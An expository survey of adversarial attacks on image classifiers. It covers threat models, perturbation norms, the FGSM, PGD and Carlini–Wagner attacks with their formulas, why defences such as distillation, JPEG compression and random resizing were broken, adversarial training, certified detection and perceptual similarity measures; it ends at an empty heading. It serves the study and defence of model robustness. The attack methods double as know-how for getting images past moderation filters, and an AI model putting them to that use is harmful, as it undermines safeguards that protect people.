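# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: visibility, model access, transfer and effect on human reviewers

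## What an adversarial image is and how an attack is described

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, or made from scratch, to make a computer vision model give a wrong output. For example, the model may misread a road sign or classify a nude photograph as harmless. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) says that researchers study such images both because an attacker might exploit them and because they reveal how fragile otherwise accurate models can be.

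Attacks differ mainly in whether people notice the change, how much access to the model the attacker needs, whether an image made against one model also fools another, and what happens when a person reviews the image.

### What a classifier takes in and returns

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into a label. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 brightness values, usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour photograph has three values per pixel. The classifier computes a score for each class (ten for digits), often converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the highest-scoring class as the label. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until most of the labels are correct.

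Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, describe a teaching experiment in which their small network correctly labelled a handwritten 7 with a probability of 0.9986. They then changed the pixel values, none by more than 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 steps between black and white. The network labelled the altered image a 1, with a probability of 0.7069. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation.

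Much of the literature reserves the term "adversarial" for a small perturbation of an image that the model originally classified correctly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The broader definition is more useful here because it also covers printed stickers, disguises and images made from scratch.

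### How researchers found the effect

People were evading classifiers well before anyone tried it on photographs. In 2004, researchers fooled simple spam filters by changing words in the body of an email. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to early work on spam and malware. Two groups later turned to images at about the same time, from different starting points.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, on 100 digits to tell a 3 from a 7. For a 3 that the model classified correctly, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to change the model's score fastest. They followed it in small steps, capping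 the total change at 5,000 grey levels, or about six per pixel on average. The model classified the result as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. In a second version, they added a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of how deep networks represent images. In their best-known illustration, a network labels altered photographs of unrelated things "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later listed that study's most important findings in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In some collections of photographs, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training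 data. Simple models were vulnerable too, so depth was not the cause. Adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial images so that it resists them, showed some benefit but was too slow to be practical.

Both groups limited how much the altered image could differ from the original. For Biggio and colleagues, the limit represented the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense. In the work that followed Szegedy and colleagues, it came to represent what a person would fail to notice. Much of the later disagreement over how realistic these attacks are comes from this difference.

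### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model and what changes the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that any claim that a model is secure must come with a threat model, because otherwise no experiment could prove the claim wrong.

The goal of an untargeted attack is to get any wrong label, so that a picture of a cat is classified as something other than a cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "dog". When a classifier has only two outputs, as with a filter that flags prohibited images, the direction of the error matters more than this distinction. An attacker may want the filter to pass a prohibited image or to flag a harmless one. These errors harm different people, and a system may guard well against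 one and poorly against the other.

An attacker may know everything about the target model or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. All other attacks are black-box, and *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) sorts most of these by what the attacker gets back from the model. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them according to its answers, which may include the score for every class or only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image against a surrogate, a model the attacker holds as a stand-in for the target, and hopes that the image fools the target as well. Some transfer attacks still query the target to label the surrogate's training data, while others need no contact with it until the attacker submits the finished image.

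Biggio and colleagues had already tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target, though on PDF malware rather than images. Their basic attack succeeded only slightly less often with a surrogate trained on 100 files labelled by the target than with full knowledge. For deployed systems, the intermediate cases may be less common than the research suggests. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or do neither.

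Carlini and colleagues nonetheless recommend testing defences against an attacker who knows everything, because a model that withstands such an attacker will also withstand a less informed one, and the reverse does not hold. The advice suits a defender who wants a guarantee, but such tests give little indication of how often real attackers will succeed.

### Measuring the size of a change

The usual way to limit the permitted changes is to set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and forbid any perturbation larger than that. Size here means an ℓp norm. If δ is the perturbation and δᵢ the change to the i-th value, the general formula is

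‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Three versions of the norm are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. Strictly, the ℓ0 norm is a count and does not come from the formula.

The choice of norm determines which altered images an attacker may use. If an attacker shifts all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 0.15, the perturbation measures 0.15 in ℓ∞, 4.2 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white measures 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 therefore allows the faint change to the whole picture and forbids the single white dot, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 does the opposite.

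None of these numbers measures what a person sees. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm, because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Researchers disagree about which images to include in the denominator. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the model to have classified the original image correctly. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, counts only images that the model first classified correctly, and so does *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule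 Reconstructions* (2019) divides by all inputs, so images the model would have misclassified anyway count as successes.

The accuracies that Hummel and colleagues report for a one-step white-box attack show how much this matters. Their network correctly classified 98.63% of the clean test images. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming that every image the network misclassified before the attack was still misclassified after it.

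| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under attack | Success rate over all images | Success rate over images first read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 2.33% | 0.97% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 4.97% | 3.65% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 39.80% | 38.96% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 98.28% | 98.26% |

The two rates are nearly the same at the largest budget, but one is more than twice the other at the smallest budget. An attacker who changed nothing would still score 1.37% over all images.

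The gap widens when the model is poor to begin with. Szegedy and colleagues tested a weak digit classifier on images made against another model and recorded an error of 22.7%. The classifier already misread 21.2% of its clean training images, so the attack may have changed the answer on only about 2% of the images the classifier had right.

Success rates also depend on the budget, the attacker's access and whether the attack is targeted, so a shared denominator is not enough for a fair comparison. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that comparisons between papers are invalid where these conditions differ.

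### Five kinds of permitted change

A budget is only one way to define what an attacker may do. Gilmer and colleagues started from situations in which someone would have a reason to attack, asked what the attacker could do in each, and arrived at five sets of rules, from strictest to loosest.

Under the rule of *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Small ℓp budgets are meant to capture this setting. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow this rule and found no compelling example. Someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car can put obvious stickers on a stop sign or knock it over, so they don't need the subtle alterations usually given as an example.

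In a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also starts from an image they did not choose, but can make any change that leaves the content intact. An everyday example is a pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate has to get past an automatic copyright check, and viewers will put up with odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen as long as they can follow the fight.

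With a *non-suspicious input*, the attacker may present anything that a person would take for real, and it doesn't have to stay close to an original. For example, someone banned from a building with face recognition at the door can wear any disguise that the guards would take for an ordinary uncovered face.

A *content-constrained input* must carry some payload but can otherwise look like anything. For example, a spammer can compose an image attachment from scratch, in any style, as long as the advertisement is readable.

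An *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can put any object in front of the camera, however strange it looks, because nobody else is watching.

An adversarial patch is a visible printed or pasted region designed to change the model's output. It fits several of these rules but not the strictest. Whether it would work in practice depends on who is looking, which ε does not measure.

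### Three questions about the people who look

Claims that an attack "fools the model but not people" tend to merge three separate questions.

Whether a viewer notices a change depends on more than the image. Gilmer and colleagues mention how long the person has to look and whether they have any motive to search for differences. It also depends on whether the viewer can compare the image with the original, which is rarely available outside a laboratory.

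An attack can be described by whether the viewer still sees the true content. The boxing audience notices the cropping at once but still sees a boxing match. Biggio and colleagues' blended digit is a harder case, since a person might hesitate over whether it is a 3 or a 7. If people no longer agree on what an image shows, it is doubtful whether the model has made a mistake.

An attack can be described by whether the viewer makes the right decision. This applies above all to a human reviewer, someone who checks an image or a model's decision about it, such as a content moderator or a radiologist. A reviewer can miss the perturbation and still decide correctly because the content is plain. Seeing the content doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since the reviewer can, for instance, defer to the model's wrong label. If an image evades the filter that selects cases for review, no reviewer sees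 it unless a user complains.

Sometimes human review defeats the purpose of an attack. Gilmer and colleagues consider a licence plate altered so that traffic cameras misread it, and conclude that the misreading would only guarantee that a human checks the photograph. An altered cheque also fails once a bank teller compares the image with the transaction. The boxing audience, by contrast, is on the attacker's side and will not report anything.

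### Which studies can answer which question

Laboratory attacks with full access to the model can show that an image it misclassifies exists within a given budget, but not that an outsider would find one. Testing that requires query experiments, which count how many images an attacker must send before the model's answers lead to a successful attack, and transfer tests, which measure how often a second model misclassifies an image made on a surrogate. Audits of commercial vision services try similar attacks on products whose parameters the researchers do not have. In physical trials, researchers print the image or patch and put it in front of a camera, where distance, angle and lighting can spoil the effect.

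Evidence about people comes from other kinds of research. In a perception experiment, volunteers view clean and altered images under controlled conditions, and researchers record what they notice or name. This helps answer the first two questions about viewers. Answering the third requires a reader study, in which professionals do something close to their normal job with attacked images among the cases. Field observations and surveys can show which attacks people use outside the laboratory, but they miss any attack that nobody detected.

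## Laboratory attacks with full access to the model

With full access to a model, an attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the output. Three methods based on this calculation appear throughout the laboratory evidence: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The fast gradient sign method came from an argument about linear models, which also helps explain why changes too small to matter at any one pixel can together change the label.

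### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave too much like linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score changes by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε:

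δ = ε · sign(w)

The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget ε limits the change to each input separately, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets bigger.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.001 and that ε is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white. Each input can then move the score by only about 0.000008, but if all of them push the same way, the score moves by

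(2/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical movement (the root mean square) is then

(2/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.003

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 388 times the effect of the random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. This is why an image can keep its label under considerable random noise and still lose it to a much fainter, calculated change. Whether a movement of 1.18 changes the label depends on how far ahead the top class was.

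### The fast gradient sign method

Close to a given image, a deep network may behave roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this approximation.

The attacker wants to increase the loss, L(θ, x, y), which depends on the parameters θ, the image x and the correct label y. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

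x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient with one backward pass, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested it on a simple model that separated 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the success of a method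 that needs so little computation as evidence for their linear explanation.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which can be a poor guide once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. Each step has the form

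xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four steps in the same direction take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the process from several starting points.

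In general, such a search is not guaranteed to find the most damaging image available. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They observed these similar losses only in experiments on the networks they tested, and they accepted that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist.

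The advantage of multiple steps over a single step depends on the perturbation budget. Hummel and colleagues also ran PGD, with 20 steps, on their small digit classifier. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was only 0.09 percentage points lower under PGD than under FGSM. At ε = 0.15, accuracy was 32.47% under PGD and 60.20% under FGSM.

### Where the linear explanation stops

On a linear two-class model, extra steps would not improve the attack at any budget, because the first step would already be the best one available. The widening gap between FGSM and PGD therefore shows that a linear approximation of the model becomes less accurate as the image moves further from its starting point. Mądry and colleagues observed this directly. As they increased the budget, PGD's perturbations aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it.

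*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption more closely. Many common networks consist of a very large number of joined linear pieces, and the study counted the pieces along straight lines from images to their attacked versions. If the linear explanation were literally true, each line would lie within one piece. Instead, the lines crossed many pieces, and lines in FGSM directions tended to cross more than lines in random directions. The study concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

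That conclusion is probably too strong, because a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's score along the line between an original and an adversarial image, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported that the score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The worked example still explains well how tiny changes accumulate, but it cannot predict how large a perturbation a particular deep network will withstand, because the network's effective weights differ from image to image and change as the image is perturbed.

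### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. The Carlini and Wagner attack fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Optimisation software cannot easily handle the requirement that the classifier must output label t, so the attack replaces it with a penalty. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker minimises

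‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty f is positive while any other class scores higher than the target t, and falls to zero when t's score equals the highest of the other scores. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until t's score exceeds the highest other score by κ.

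The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the attack fails to reach the target label, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works over 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. The attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w instead of clipping the pixels. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every choice of w gives a valid pixel. At the end, the attack rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Rounding can undo a very faint perturbation, so the reported success rates count only images that still fool the classifier afterwards.

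Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found about a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used. When a network is very confident, small changes to the image barely change its probabilities, so the gradient near the original image is almost zero, even though the raw scores still change.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also compared the attack's ℓ∞ version with simpler methods on Inception v3, an undefended network. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average ℓ∞ size of the successful perturbations.

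| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

An attack counts as successful in these rates however much it changes the image, so the rates mean little without the figures in brackets. The Carlini and Wagner perturbations averaged about 1 on the 0–255 scale when any wrong label would do, and about 2.5 when the target was the least likely label. Attacks that took a single gradient step could cause a misclassification but almost never produced a chosen label. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

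In later tests, attacks on undefended models have been just as successful. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. The network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The section on visibility discusses whether people would notice a change of that size.

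### Why so many defences failed

Defensive distillation was an early defence that seemed to work, because existing attacks failed against it. The developer trains one network, uses its softened probabilities as labels for training a second, and deploys the second. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the defence made adversarial images harder to find but did not remove them. The second network's inflated raw scores had kept the usual attacks from working out which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores down during the attack, made two other small changes to the method, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

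The same thing happened to more defences two years later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that some part of the defence leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' developers had chosen. The table shows four of the seven, and adversarial training for comparison.

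| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image first | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
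| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The adaptations were fairly simple. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values off, and rounding has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues compressed the image as normal but calculated the gradient as though compression had not changed the image, which works because a compressed image looks much like the original. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws so that the perturbation worked whichever alteration came up. The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible.

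An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Testing a defence against older, fixed attacks shows only that those attacks fail. A single successful attack refutes a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack will succeed.

Published results can sometimes reveal that an attack failed because it was flawed. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, and iterative attacks at least as well as single-step ones. A larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If the results for a defence break one of these rules, Athalye and colleagues advise looking for a flaw in the attack before concluding that the defence works.

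Researchers have known about these signs since 2018, but flawed evaluations have continued to pass review. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence that a major security conference had accepted that year. Its developers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing methods. They reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible because that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code that had been replacing a good gradient with a poor one, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at 8/255. The developers revised the code three times, and each revision had a new fault that a one-line change exposed. In the last version the gradient pointed the wrong way, so stepping in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to 4%.

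Designing a new attack for every defence takes skilled labour, so researchers also use an automatic test. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four different attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all of them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that AutoAttack gave 48 of 49 defences a lower accuracy than their original papers had claimed. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench.

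AutoAttack does not replace adaptive testing, because it runs the same four attacks on every defence and developers can, deliberately or not, build a defence that works against those four in particular. The *RobustBench* paper invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason. Robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit. Each image misclassified under attack is a proven failure, but the images still classified correctly may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

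### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than the other defences in the table. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a contest between two optimisation problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most for a given training image. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower the average (E) of that worst loss across the training data. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images and trains on the results.

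The protection a network gains from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes an early version, in which training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size only cut it to 86.2%, much as the linear example would predict. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained only on FGSM images learns to handle that narrow set of images and has no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how the network would have fared against a stronger attack.

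"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and a budget of 8/255 classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. AutoAttack, a stronger test, later reduced the accuracy of a version of this network to 44.04%, according to RobustBench. This drop of less than two points is good reason to believe the original result, since most other defences lost far more accuracy under stronger attacks.

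Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind and size of change it was trained on. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond that value. Athalye and colleagues found that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against attacks that use a different measure of change. Stickers, crops and other visible changes fall outside these limits.

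#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but rarely report what an undefended model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 defended models on RobustBench. The last two columns below show the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the defended models and two baselines, first an undefended network of the same or a similar design and then the best undefended model on record. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

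| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Behind similar design | Behind best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The comparison with a similar design is the fairer measure of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models often have better designs and more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the 186 models nobody had published a figure for the exact design and Bunzel had to use a related one. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but the ordinary networks there used an older training recipe, so the gap to a well-trained modern version would probably be wider.

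Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Generalist++* (2025), ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network, reached only 64.02% on clean ImageNet images after standard adversarial training. A modified training method raised this to 65.48% and slightly improved robustness. Because every round of training has to include an attack, the experiments used three PGD steps per image instead of ten to save computation.

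Most users are affected by the loss of clean accuracy every day but benefit from the protection only when someone attacks. Eight extra errors per 100 ordinary images may be worth accepting in a face-recognition lock but not in software that sorts holiday photographs.

#### The best current results

The most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. In late 2020, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench was 65.87%.

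On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The 30 defended models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack at that budget. The leading models do better, but their results aren't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 record because the budget is smaller and ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than 10.

### Guarantees instead of tests

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget will change the label, even one from an attack that nobody has tried. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe the two main approaches for ℓ2 budgets. Randomised smoothing classifies hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each image and takes a majority vote, which is too slow for real-time use. The other approach restricts the network's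 design so that a small change to the image cannot change the output much, but this lowers accuracy on clean images.

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that rejects suspicious images instead of classifying them. A system could send the rejected images to a human reviewer. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every adversarial test image within the perturbation budget, although the proof covered only 62–82% of them.

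The false alarm rate varied widely. At a small ℓ2 budget of 0.1, one version refused 3.6% of clean images on a large modern network. At a budget of 0.5, it refused 93.6% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which adversarial training reduced to 32.2%. A content moderation team could probably cope with a rate of 3.6%, but at 32.2% or 93.6% the detector would send so many harmless images for review that it would hardly be worth running.

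### Who has full access

None of these results shows that a real attacker would have the access needed to calculate such images, or would choose to calculate them when a sticker or a crop might work. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has every parameter, though they acknowledge that the service may reveal none of them to its users. That assumption suits a test of a defence, but in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, outsiders could generally do no more than query a model.

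Open-weight models are an important exception, because anyone can download their parameters and compute gradients on their own computer without sending any images to the deployed system. The *RobustBench* library alone offers more than 80 defended models for download. If a company runs a published model unchanged and an attacker learns which one it is, the attacker has the same access as the researchers in these experiments. If the company has retrained the model on its own data, the attacker has only a similar model, and success depends on whether adversarial images made for that model also fool the company's version. If the company has kept the parameters private, the attacker can use only black-box attacks.

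## How visible the changes are

Not all adversarial changes to images are imperceptible, although papers often describe them that way. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* after testing the claim on viewers. The claim is broadly true of the faintest attacks on undefended models, which may change each pixel by only one or two steps out of 255. When researchers test defences, they commonly allow changes large enough for most people to spot if told to look.

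### What the pixel norms leave out

An ℓp norm does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall. The table gives three norms for some changes to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The ℓ2 distance in the top row, for example, is (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

| Change | ℓ0 (values changed) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | What a viewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves up or down by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 | Faint grain, mostly in flat areas |
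| A black square of 7 × 7 pixels turns white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 | A white dot |
| An image with a black left half and a white right half shifts sideways by one pixel | 672 | 25.9 | 1 | No difference |

The shift has more than twice the ℓ2 size of the noise, yet nobody would notice it without flicking between the two versions. The same can happen with ordinary photographs. A one-pixel shift is larger than the noise whenever neighbouring pixels differ by more than eight steps (root mean square), as they easily can in grass or gravel. If they differ by 20 steps, its ℓ2 size is about 30.4.

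Two images can also be close in ℓ2 and show different things. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) gives an example in which changing one pixel makes a human read a 6 as a 5, although the ℓ2 difference is less than 1%. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) compares real handwritten digits, including a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.15 gives a distance of 4.2, so by this measure the 7 is closer to the 9 than to a slightly noisy copy of itself.

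The ℓ∞ norm became popular partly because digital devices such as cameras and scanners round off their readings, so they cannot register a change below a certain size at any single pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because people also respond to how many pixels have changed.

### Structural similarity and learned distance

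Structural similarity (SSIM) comes closer to human sight. It compares two images through small windows, looking at average brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Noise hardly affects average brightness, and without that part the score for a window is

(2σₓᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C)

Here σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the pixel values in the two versions, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and C is a small constant, usually about 58.5 on the 0–255 scale.

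Suppose an attack moves every pixel up or down by eight steps, which adds a variance of 64. In a patch of plain sky with no variance, the score falls to 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. In foliage where the pixel values have a standard deviation of 40, the score with the same noise is about 0.98. Each ℓp norm gives the same result for both patches, but a viewer is much more likely to see the noise in the sky.

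SSIM compares each window in one image with the window in the same position in the other. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, and the score drops to nearly −1, the lowest possible, even though a viewer sees the same stripes. Researchers often calculate SSIM on brightness alone, which can miss a change of colour.

Multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM) repeats the SSIM comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images. This partly accounts for viewing distance, since fine grain that is visible up close disappears in the smaller copies. The windows still have fixed positions at each scale.

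Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance, so a lower value means the images are more alike. To calculate it, a program runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, layer by layer and position by position. It then adds up the differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than a pixel norm does. However, because it depends on a neural network, an attacker can in principle craft changes that mislead that network too.

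None of these measures accounts for what the picture shows or what the viewer is trying to do. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on attacks with no pixel budget and found that many never checked image quality. Others used only automated measures, which predict human perception poorly, instead of asking people to judge the images.

### How much noise people notice

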